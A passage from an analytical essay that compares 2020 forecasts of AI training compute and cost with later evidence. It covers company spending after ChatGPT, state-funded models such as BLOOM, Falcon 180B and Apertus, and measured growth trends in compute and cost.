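By 2022 or 2023, renting the hardware for a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute cost about $120 million. That was an eighth of the forecast $1 billion and a third of what his higher price implied. Because Google used its own chips, Gemini Ultra's amortised cost per PFLOP/s-day was about twice the $25 that he had doubted anyone could reach.

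Companies that held off on larger runs in 2020 and 2021 saved money by waiting. At the rental price of GPT-3's compute, a run 160 times as large would have cost nearly $700 million. They later paid less than a third of that, though this does not show that they waited to save money.

Jones's billion-dollar figure looks more reasonable as an investment in hardware. Training GPT-4 required a cluster worth around $800 million, and Gemini Ultra required hardware worth around $600 million. Jones had compared his figure with large companies' annual spending on research and capital investment, and a cluster is a capital investment. But its owner can train many models on it or rent it out, so buying one commits far less money to any single model than his phrase suggests. Neither run cost a billion dollars when measured by rental or amortised cost.

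### The spending that followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, an improved successor to GPT-3, which developers had been able to use for over two years. The main change was that anyone could now try the product, rather than a jump in compute. In January 2023 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, announced a new multi-year investment. Microsoft said only that it was worth billions of dollars, but press reports put it at $10 billion.

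The timing of Microsoft's investment suggests that either ChatGPT or GPT-4 could have prompted it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 five months earlier, and although the public had not seen the model, Microsoft, as OpenAI's largest investor and supplier of computers, probably knew how good it was.

Nvidia's sales are a broader measure because they cover most of the industry. The United Nations University puts the company's share of the world's installed AI computing capacity at over 60%. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $1.9 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2021, the first winter after GPT-3. Over the next two years, when GPT-3 should have had its effect, quarterly revenue nearly doubled, reaching $3.6 billion just after ChatGPT's release. A year later it had grown fivefold, to $18.4 billion.

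Revenue can rise through higher prices alone, so the quantity of computing matters too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew at a rate of roughly 6x per year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024. Nvidia's new chip, the H100, led the surge. The same source finds that performance per dollar hardly changed between 2023 and mid-2024, so companies were getting more capacity by spending more.

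In 2021, Gwern thought Anthropic was in no hurry to scale up. But Meyer reports that in August 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that models costing over $1 billion would appear the following year.

The chip shortage complicates the comparison with 2021 and 2022, because low sales are poor evidence of low demand when customers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver.

### Whether GPT-3 was the trigger

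Jones claimed that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger "at Google, Facebook and the like". A defender can reply that it did, but more slowly than he expected. OpenAI, DeepMind and Google trained GPT-4, Gopher and PaLM after seeing GPT-3 succeed, and finished training all three before ChatGPT existed.

There is good evidence that GPT-3 changed research plans at Google. In a comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written about two years after the post, Gwern judged that DeepMind had turned towards scale fairly quickly, based on when it seemed to have started work on Gopher, and that Google Brain had done so somewhat more slowly. Epoch AI also describes the large language models that followed GPT-3, such as Jurassic-1, as inspired by the GPT series.

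It did not change budgets by nearly as much as forecast. Gopher used twice as much compute as GPT-3, and PaLM eight times as much. In the same comment, Gwern thought that orders from the top were now holding Google's laboratories back more than doubts about scale, and that researchers were leaving for start-ups where they could release products. Facebook, by then called Meta, fits Jones's claim least well. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, still scoffed at scaling, and Gwern described its researchers as adopting it reluctantly because nothing else gave results worth publishing. Meta's first known hundredfold run came four years after Jones's post.

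GPT-4 is the strongest evidence for Jones's forecast. Its training run used hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars and ended three months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted it. But the forecast was about companies that had not yet bet on scale, and OpenAI had done so before anyone else. Microsoft had invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI therefore hardly needed GPT-3 as a reason to scale up, though GPT-3 showed both companies that the bet was paying off and probably made the next step easier to approve.

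The order of events suggests that ChatGPT prompted Google's hundredfold run. Google had enough chips for a run of that size from 2021, but did not announce a model trained at that scale until a year after ChatGPT had become a commercial threat. That year was more than enough time for a training run of three or four months. However, Google has not disclosed when it approved Gemini's budget, and some of the work may have begun earlier.

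The largest training runs did not grow faster immediately after ChatGPT's release, which weakens the view that the chatbot set off the whole increase. The record for training compute rose 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in a little over two years. It then rose by a factor of 2.4 in the 14 months or so between the end of GPT-4's training and the end of Gemini Ultra's. This was partly because chips ordered in 2023 had to be made and installed before they could train a model. Companies also used the new capacity for other purposes, including running finished models for millions of customers.

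The change after ChatGPT is clearer in the number of companies training large models. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about 32 times GPT-3's compute. Of these, only GPT-4 is known to have finished training before ChatGPT's release. The others include models from Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, the French company Mistral and several Chinese developers.

GPT-3 was still a necessary step, since ChatGPT was built on GPT-3's successor. But Jones had expected executives to act on a research result, and they waited until they could see a product with customers. Some of his readers had predicted this, citing carmakers' slow move to electric cars.

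## What governments trained, 2021 to 2026

In July 2020 Jones suggested that nation-states might one day take over funding much larger models, as the United States had funded the Apollo program. Private companies trained GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the largest models of 2022 and 2023. By late 2026 no government was publicly known to have trained or paid for a model that used even 100 times GPT-3's compute. The largest well-documented state-funded run, for the Swiss model Apertus-70B, used about 21 times GPT-3's compute.

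A government can train a model through its own institutes, pay others to train one, or lend a public supercomputer for training. The main cases combine these roles.

| Model | Date | The state's part | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Largest company run known at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | China funded the institute | Unknown | Unknown | 1 (GPT-3) |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | France lent a supercomputer | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 | 9 (Minerva) |
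| Falcon 180B | 2023 | Abu Dhabi's own institute trained it on rented chips | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 | 67 (GPT-4) |
| Apertus-70B | September 2025 | Swiss public universities trained it on a public supercomputer | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 21 | About 1,600 (Grok 4) |

### Wu Dao 2.0

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) presented Wu Dao 2.0 a year after GPT-3. Feng, in the *South China Morning Post*, describes BAAI as a government-funded, non-profit institute and says more than 100 scientists worked on the model. It handled text and images, in Chinese and English. Jie Tang, a professor at Tsinghua University, led the work, according to the university's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*.

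Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, seemed to show a state overtaking the companies. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, wrote that the laboratory had "toppled" OpenAI in the contest to train the model with the most parameters. But Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, built with FastMoE (KDnuggets, *Five Key Facts About Wu Dao 2.0*, 2021). Its training compute is not publicly known, but like Google's Switch Transformer, which had nearly as many parameters, it may well have used less than GPT-3.

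BAAI later released BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports that the Chinese race to build larger models died down after DeepMind's Chinchilla showed how much training data mattered. Neither BaGuaLu nor BAAI's earlier model is good evidence of a large state budget for training.

### BLOOM

In 2021 the start-up Hugging Face launched BigScience, the project that produced BLOOM, and about a thousand researchers contributed. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), the motive was that universities and non-profits found large models hard to build or study because only a few industrial laboratories had the resources.

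France supplied the machine, Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer. The organisers applied for 5 million hours on it in February 2021, according to BigScience, and ITPro Today's *Meet BLOOM* puts the value of the grant at $3 million. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's technical paper, reports that the final training run took about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips. The model has 176 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 366 billion tokens:

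6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The team had planned for 341 billion tokens. It added another 25 billion after DeepMind published the Chinchilla results during the run.

The final run used 1.08 million chip-hours. At $1.40 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Stanford HAI's estimate for GPT-4, renting the chips would have cost $1.5 million. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, from the French national research centre (CNRS), gives 5 million hours for the model, as does the grant application. The larger figure probably includes experiments and smaller versions.

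In 2023 the French state gave GENCI, the agency that owns Jean Zay, €40 million to extend the computer and another €10 million for staff to support AI researchers, according to CNRS. The €40 million was about a twentieth of the estimated purchase price of the cluster that trained GPT-4.

### Falcon 180B

Falcon 180B is the clearest case of a state body training a large model itself. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, began training the Falcon models in December 2022. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that Falcon 180B, the largest, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using 43,500 PFLOP/s-days of compute. That is 12 times the compute used for GPT-3 and 1.5 times what Google used for PaLM.

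The institute had the staff but rented the chips, up to 4,096 A100s, from Amazon. The paper doesn't include the price of the training. If the chips ran at a third to a half of their peak speed, the run took 6.7 million to 10 million chip-hours and would have cost $9 million to $14 million at $1.40 per chip-hour. Google's rental-equivalent cost for PaLM was in the same range, so Abu Dhabi was spending about as much as a company's research division had a year earlier.

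Almazrouei and colleagues described Falcon 180B's training run as the largest openly documented one, and estimated that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in compute. GPT-4 had used more than five times as much compute as Falcon 180B.

### Apertus and the widening gap

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained Apertus-70B with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on the centre's Alps machine. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates the model's training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that the rule of 6 gives. The main run used up to 4,096 chips and about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own model, those hours would cost $12 million.

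State-backed developers in China, the Gulf, South Korea or India may have trained larger models without publishing the figures. Among documented runs, though, the gap in training compute between governments and companies has grown. Minerva used about seven times as much compute as BLOOM, and GPT-4 used between five and six times as much as Falcon 180B. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released two months before the Swiss model Apertus, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 74 times as much as Apertus. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had already used nearly six times as much as Apertus.

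Cost explains much of this. From Falcon 180B to Apertus, public spending on a single run stayed at roughly $10 million, while companies moved to runs costing ten times as much or more. Compute became cheaper over that period, so the Swiss team could use nearly twice as much for Apertus as Abu Dhabi had for Falcon 180B, for about the same money.

### What the newer programmes have trained

The European Union's AI "gigafactories" have trained nothing because nobody has built one. The EU opened a call for proposals on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Firms can receive €10 billion in funding to build them, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) gives a larger total, €30 billion, but notes that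 only about €1 billion was committed.

If the full €30 billion arrived, each of the seven sites would have about €4.3 billion, or $4.9 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At the speed per chip achieved in training Apertus, such a cluster could finish a thousandfold run in about four months. The plan could therefore fund computers large enough for such a run, but it subsidises the firms that build them and does not commit the EU to training a model.

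The American programme is further along. The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes a $5 billion launch in July 2026. By October, the mission had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

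None of these projects is publicly known to have produced a training run on the scale of Apertus. Companies supply much of the Genesis Mission's AI. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

Britain, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have also invested in public computing for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 machines, found that most such projects were much smaller than the leading American systems. No British public training run comparable to Apertus is known. The situation in China is less clear, partly because owners there stopped submitting their machines to the Top500, the main international ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is well documented, came from a private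 company.

### Whether governments lacked the means

One explanation is that companies moved first and now hold the chips and the people. This fits well with the survey's data on ownership, in which companies' share of AI supercomputing performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Governments kept building, but the performance of their leading machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' machines. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion, against $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines.

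The survey covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, and it probably misses more of the companies' machines than the governments', so the shift may be even larger.

However, a shortage of chips cannot explain why the American government trained no hundredfold model. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, could perform 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at the precision commonly used for AI. That was nearly twice the combined peak speed of the 25,000 chips on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 in the same year. At a third of its peak, Frontier would have needed:

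(3.14 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4.8 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 6.5 million seconds, or 76 days

The table gives similar estimates for two newer machines, El Capitan and Alps. The El Capitan estimate is again based on an assumed third of peak speed. The Alps estimate is scaled up from 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is the time, including interruptions, that Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider realistic for repeating the Apertus run.

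| Public machine | Country | Time for a hundredfold run on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | United States | 76 days |
| Alps | Switzerland | 160 days |
| El Capitan | United States | 25 days |

These times are optimistic, since software that works well on a few thousand chips may slow down on many more. Governments also bought the machines for many fields of science, and a hundredfold run would have displaced climate models and physics simulations for months.

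The change of use caused problems in Switzerland. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparing the training text slowed the shared file storage for other users. Web crawling from the centre looked so much like a cyberattack that internet providers raised alarms. During training, engineers had to move the data to faster storage and work around faults in the chips' driver software and the operating system.

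Solving such problems takes experienced staff. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists data engineering, infrastructure, model training and safety testing among the skills a government needs, and warns that a team without experience incurs a "design tax" on its early choices. The Swiss team solved its problems with help from engineers at Nvidia and the computer maker HPE.

Outside the United States, chips were a more serious limit. The survey counted operational machines equivalent to 110,000 Nvidia H100 chips in China, 50,000 in the whole EU and 850,000 in the United States. Even allowing for the survey's low coverage, a European government would have needed a large part of the region's capacity to train a single frontier model. China also faced American export controls on the best chips.

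### Whether governments wanted to

The other explanation is that governments preferred to regulate, buy and subsidise AI. Many uses do not require a frontier model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that training a usable national model on H100s would cost $8 million to $14 million. It argues that governments need not match the leading companies if a model is good enough for their institutions. Apertus fits this reasoning, since its developers focused on covering more than 1,800 languages and respecting website owners' objections to the use of their text.

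Choice better explains what the United States did. It had the hardware for a hundredfold run and could have hired staff or contractors, but it used its machines for science and later turned to companies for AI. For smaller countries, the lack of chips and staff probably mattered more. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because once companies were selling access to better models, a government had less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its own.

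### A conditional suggestion

Jones expected companies to pay for the first thousandfold increase. He thought states might take over only after that, if the earlier models had proved their value. Companies have so far raised the money for larger runs without needing a state to take over, so his suggestion remains untested.

That could change if costs keep rising. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a run of 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030, and the cluster and training would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far more than the $20 billion to $50 billion that large corporate projects such as oil fields have cost, so a company would be staking its future on the result. The paper suggests that states and companies could pool their money instead.

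The lack of an Apollo-sized project is therefore weak evidence against Jones's forecast. Dewey's forecast also remains untested, because he expected national megaprojects between 2041 and 2071. In 2020, Gwern doubted that the US government would attempt one, and so far it hasn't.

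## The measured growth of training compute and cost

After GPT-3, the compute used in the largest training runs grew at a fairly steady rate. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since 2020 training compute had grown fivefold a year and training cost 3.5-fold. At those rates, a run using 100 times GPT-3's compute would come about three years after GPT-3, and a billion-dollar run a little over four years after it. Rates in other studies ranged from 1.6-fold to 11-fold a year, mainly because the studies covered different models and years.

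### How researchers fit a growth rate

Two models make a poor measure of growth, because records come in jumps. Between GPT-3 and PaLM, the record for training compute grew at a rate of about 3 times a year. Between PaLM and GPT-4, it grew at nearly 10 times a year. Researchers therefore plot many models by publication date and find the straight line that best fits the logarithm of their compute:

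log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

A straight line on this scale means that compute grows by the same factor every year. The slope, b, is the growth in orders of magnitude a year, and it also gives the two more familiar measures:

growth per year = 10ᵇ

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ b

Epoch AI's current slope is 0.7, which gives growth of 5 times a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

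To estimate the uncertainty, researchers often draw random samples from their list of models, fit a line to each sample and report the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. For the fivefold rate, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6. The range shows how much the result depends on a few particular models, but it does not test the rule for choosing models.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* distinguishes "notable" models, which may be highly cited, widely used or historically important, from "frontier" models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Some analyses use the five largest. The forecasts made after GPT-3 concerned the largest runs, so frontier models are the fairer comparison.

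Errors in individual estimates have less effect on the measured growth rate. Even the compute figures that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 30. But compute rises more than a thousandfold across the data, and an error that shifts every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

### Compute growth, as estimated from 2018 to 2026

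OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), the best-known early estimate, estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 11-fold each year. The models ranged from AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained on two graphics cards in under a week, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which used 300,000 times as much compute.

To estimate training compute, OpenAI counted the operations in a model's design where it could. Otherwise, it assumed the chips ran at a third of their peak speed and multiplied that speed by the total chip time. The two methods gave similar results for AlexNet, 0.0054 and 0.0058 PFLOP/s-days, which supports the counting method. However, the sample had only 15 models.

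OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. Chip start-ups were promising more efficient hardware, and companies could use some of the many chips they already owned for running finished models to train new ones. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, telling a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years. AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,860 PFLOP/s-days of compute. Tenfold annual growth from there would have reached 186 million PFLOP/s-days by 2023, but GPT-4 used about 243,000.

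Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 models, the oldest from 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of improvement in chips. After 2010, it doubled about every six months for most models. They treated a small group of very large models separately, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute in this group doubled only about every ten months.

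The separation helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. A trend line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts among ordinary models and ends among the very large ones, so it includes the jump between the groups. The researcher Lyzhov concluded in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Starting from a model as extreme as AlphaGo Zero makes later growth look slow.

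But Sevilla and colleagues admitted that they had chosen the "large-scale" models by intuition and justified it afterwards with a statistical threshold. They also warned that the slower growth might be noise. A second fit, to 19 large models instead of 16, gave a doubling time of 8 to 26 months.

Judging by later models, the caution seems to have been right. If training compute had doubled every ten months after GPT-3 in May 2020, it would have grown about 19-fold by December 2023, when Google published Gemini Ultra. Doubling every six months would have meant about 130-fold growth. Gemini Ultra used an estimated 160 times GPT-3's compute, so the six-month trend, fitted to ordinary models, predicted the largest models better than the ten-month trend, fitted to large ones.

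In 2024 Epoch AI dropped the "large-scale" category and used the ten largest models at each date instead. It found that their training compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to about 4.2 a year after 2018. The second figure leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers it to 3.3.

| Study | Models | Period | Growth per year (interval) | Doubling time |
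|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known models | 2012–2018 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 4.3 (2.5–6.9) | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3 (1.6–2.9) | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo programs | 2018–2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |
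| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 (4–6) | 5.2 months |

Growth in the training compute of the largest language models slowed around June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's publication and just when Jones expected it to speed up. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started from a low base and grew quickly until they caught up with the largest models in other fields, which they did with GPT-3.

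Epoch AI has a similar but more tentative explanation for the slowdown of 2018. Until then, researchers' experiments had used little of the compute available to them, so they could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. GPT-3 had already used 30 times that much compute. If this explanation is correct, companies in 2020 still had money to spare, as Jones said, but no longer had idle machines they could quickly spend it on.

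Epoch AI's trend for the training compute of the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The record for a single language model rose less, about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.2 times a year, partly because GPT-3 was so far ahead of other language models in 2020.

### The extrapolation to the whole of US GDP

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would soon become too expensive for anyone to sustain, as Carey argued within two months of OpenAI's analysis. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a technology company willing to spend $20 billion would reach its limit in about four years, and the US government, spending 1% of GDP, in five or six. Much cheaper hardware might add another three or four years.

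After GPT-3, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They priced compute at $450 per PFLOP/s-day, based on renting Google's TPU v3 chips and running them at peak speed. They extended the trend at that price and compared the cost of one training run with that of some very expensive projects.

The last column of the table applies the same $450 to the largest run published by each date, to show how far each run was from the line. It overstates the cost of the later runs because compute became cheaper.

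| Date | Cost on the trend line | Comparable expense | Largest published run at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | – | $1.6 million (GPT-3) |
| End of 2021 | $450 million | – | $4 million (Megatron-Turing NLG) |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $15 million (Minerva) |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson | $110 million (GPT-4) |
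| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP | $260 million (Gemini Ultra) |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | – | $2.6 billion (Grok 4) |

Lohn and Musser used the absurd result that a single training run would cost more than the whole of US GDP to show that the trend had to break within two to three years at the latest, and they suspected that it already had. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the cost of the largest run would still double about every four months, and would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026.

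Chips would run out even sooner. By December 2025, the trend would require using every AI chip in every data centre for three years to train one model, according to CSET. A tenfold error in the estimated number of chips would move that date by only a year. CSET was also concerned that data passing between thousands of chips would cause congestion.

The trend did break, and by June 2026 its extrapolation was about 10,000 times too high. But the argument only rules out continued growth of 11 times a year. It doesn't show whether growth would then fall to five times a year or stop altogether. CSET leaned towards a large slowdown, expecting the trend to "slow rather than end abruptly", with future progress coming much more from efficient algorithms and hardware than from massive increases in compute. Instead, record training compute rose almost 600-fold between Megatron-Turing NLG in October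 2021 and Grok 4.

CSET estimated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would need at least 450,000 PFLOP/s-days of compute, 124 times as much as GPT-3, and would cost about $200 million. At the rental prices of the hardware used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, that much compute would have cost nearly $150 million, so the estimate was good. CSET also thought that OpenAI had turned from building a larger model to adapting GPT-3 for products such as its programming tool Codex, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months after CSET's report.

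In a follow-up published in December 2023, the month Google announced Gemini Ultra, Lohn (2023) expected larger investments to improve performance but with sharply diminishing returns. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which accompanies that paper, *Scaling AI*, adds that compute for the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly than in the 2010s, which agrees with Epoch AI's results. It also says that demand for the largest models seemed to be weakening, but this was premature, since companies went on to spend much more.

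### Why estimates of cost growth disagree

Cottier's 2023 report for Epoch AI estimated training costs from average chip prices. Cost grew by a factor of 3.1 a year across 124 models from 2009 to 2022, but by only 1.6 a year across the 25 largest models since late 2015, partly because the costly AlphaGo programs came early in that period.

The slower trend implied that a large run would cost about $80 million at the start of 2030. GPT-4, then finished but still secret, had already cost about that much at rental prices. Cottier did not rely on this trend alone, and his best guess was that the largest run of 2025 would cost $380 million and that the cost would then grow by a factor of 1.6 each year, reaching $1 billion in 2027.

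The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues replaced average chip prices with the prices of the chips developers used. It covered 41 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest at its release.

| Study and measure | Models | Growth per year (90% interval) | Time from $5 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 2023: hardware cost, all models | 124 | 3.1 (2.3–3.6) | 4.7 years |
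| Cottier, 2023: hardware cost, largest models | 25 | 1.6 (1.3–2.5) | 11.5 years |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: amortised cost | 41 | 2.4 (2.0–2.9) | 6.1 years |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: amortised cost without Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 (2.4–3.7) | 4.8 years |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: rental cost | 36 | 2.5 (2.1–3.1) | 5.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026: training cost | – | 3.5 | 4.2 years |

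Amortised and rental costs grow at almost the same rate, so the choice between them hardly affects the slope, but it does affect the date of the first billion-dollar run. Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million in March 2023:

log(1,000 ÷ 40) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 3.7 years

The growth trend points to a billion-dollar training run in late 2026, and the paper projected that the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. The 90% interval for the growth rate gives a range of March 2026 to November 2027. Extending the rental trend from Gemini Ultra's rental cost of $191 million would instead put the first billion-dollar run in autumn 2025. The purchase price of the cluster, which also grew 2.5 times a year, would have passed $1 billion by mid-2023.

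The low prices that Cottier and colleagues estimated for Google's chips reduce the measured growth rate of training costs. Without the models trained on those chips, the rate rises from 2.4 to about 3 times a year.

The slope of the trend line also depends on its starting year. A line that begins around 2016 is flatter because it includes the AlphaGo programs near its start, while one that begins in 2020 starts just as companies were moving to much larger language models. The change in starting year and the expensive runs of the last few years probably explain a good part of the difference between the 2.4 that Epoch AI still gave in September 2025 and its current 3.5.

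For the period after GPT-3, growth of 3.5 times a year is a better estimate than 2.4, which describes a longer period that ended in 2023. Company spending supports the higher figure for recent years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts annual growth in compute spending at 4 times for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough check on the cost of single runs.

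### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run and the speed of each chip. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 27% |

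Together these three factors imply that training compute grew about 3.6 times a year, compared with 4.2 when Epoch AI measures compute directly. The two estimates differ because developers do not disclose all three factors for every model. Developers may also have become about 10% more efficient each year in using their chips, but only 22 models have the data to show this.

The same split explains why compute rose faster than cost. A developer pays for chip-hours, which depend on the number of chips and the length of the run:

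1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6 times a year

Chip-hours grew at almost the same rate as rental cost, which rose by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the price of a chip-hour must have stayed roughly constant. Each new generation of chips did more work in an hour, so developers got more computation from each chip-hour at little extra cost.

The current figures show a similar gap between growth in compute and growth in cost. If compute grows 5 times a year and cost 3.5 times, a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute each year. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023, mostly because companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute since 2020. At rental prices, it accounted for only about half of the increase from GPT-3 to PaLM.

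Training runs now use many more chips. In *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Rahman compares a Google model trained on 800 graphics processors in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 in 2024. Google used even more chips for Gemini Ultra.

Developers cannot keep increasing training compute indefinitely by lengthening runs, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer that starts later can overtake one that began a very long run on older technology. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from a factor of 5 to about 3.6. Developers could make up for this by using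 more chips.

### The forecasts compared with the trend

Jones's forecast required a hundredfold increase in 18 months:

100^(1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 21.5 times a year

The forecast implied a doubling every 2.7 months, faster than even OpenAI's 2018 trend, which would have produced a 39-fold increase in the same time. None of the measured trends supported the forecast, which depended on a sudden change in what companies wanted.

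The table gives the growth that each forecast required, starting from GPT-3's compute and a rental cost of $5 million in July 2020.

| Forecast | Deadline | Compute growth needed per year | Cost growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: a hundredfold run for $1 billion | January 2022 | 21.5 | 34 |
| Kokotajlo: 160 times GPT-3's compute | End of 2023 | 4.3 | – |
| Cotra: a $1 billion run, 1,270 times GPT-3's compute | Start of 2025 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
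| Catanzaro: $1 billion of compute time | Early 2026 | 2.4–3.7 | 2.6 |
| Measured since 2020 (Epoch AI) | – | 5 | 3.5 |

Cotra's figures are close to the measured rates, although she had no such measurements to work from. Kokotajlo's compute figure is also close. Catanzaro's forecast implied slower growth than Epoch AI has since measured.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 2.9 years to grow a hundredfold and 4.3 years to grow a thousandfold. Starting from GPT-3's publication in May 2020, compute would reach those levels in April 2023 and September 2024. If it grew fourfold a year, the dates would be September 2023 and May 2025. Gemini Ultra was published in December 2023, a few months after even the slower rate's date for hundredfold growth.

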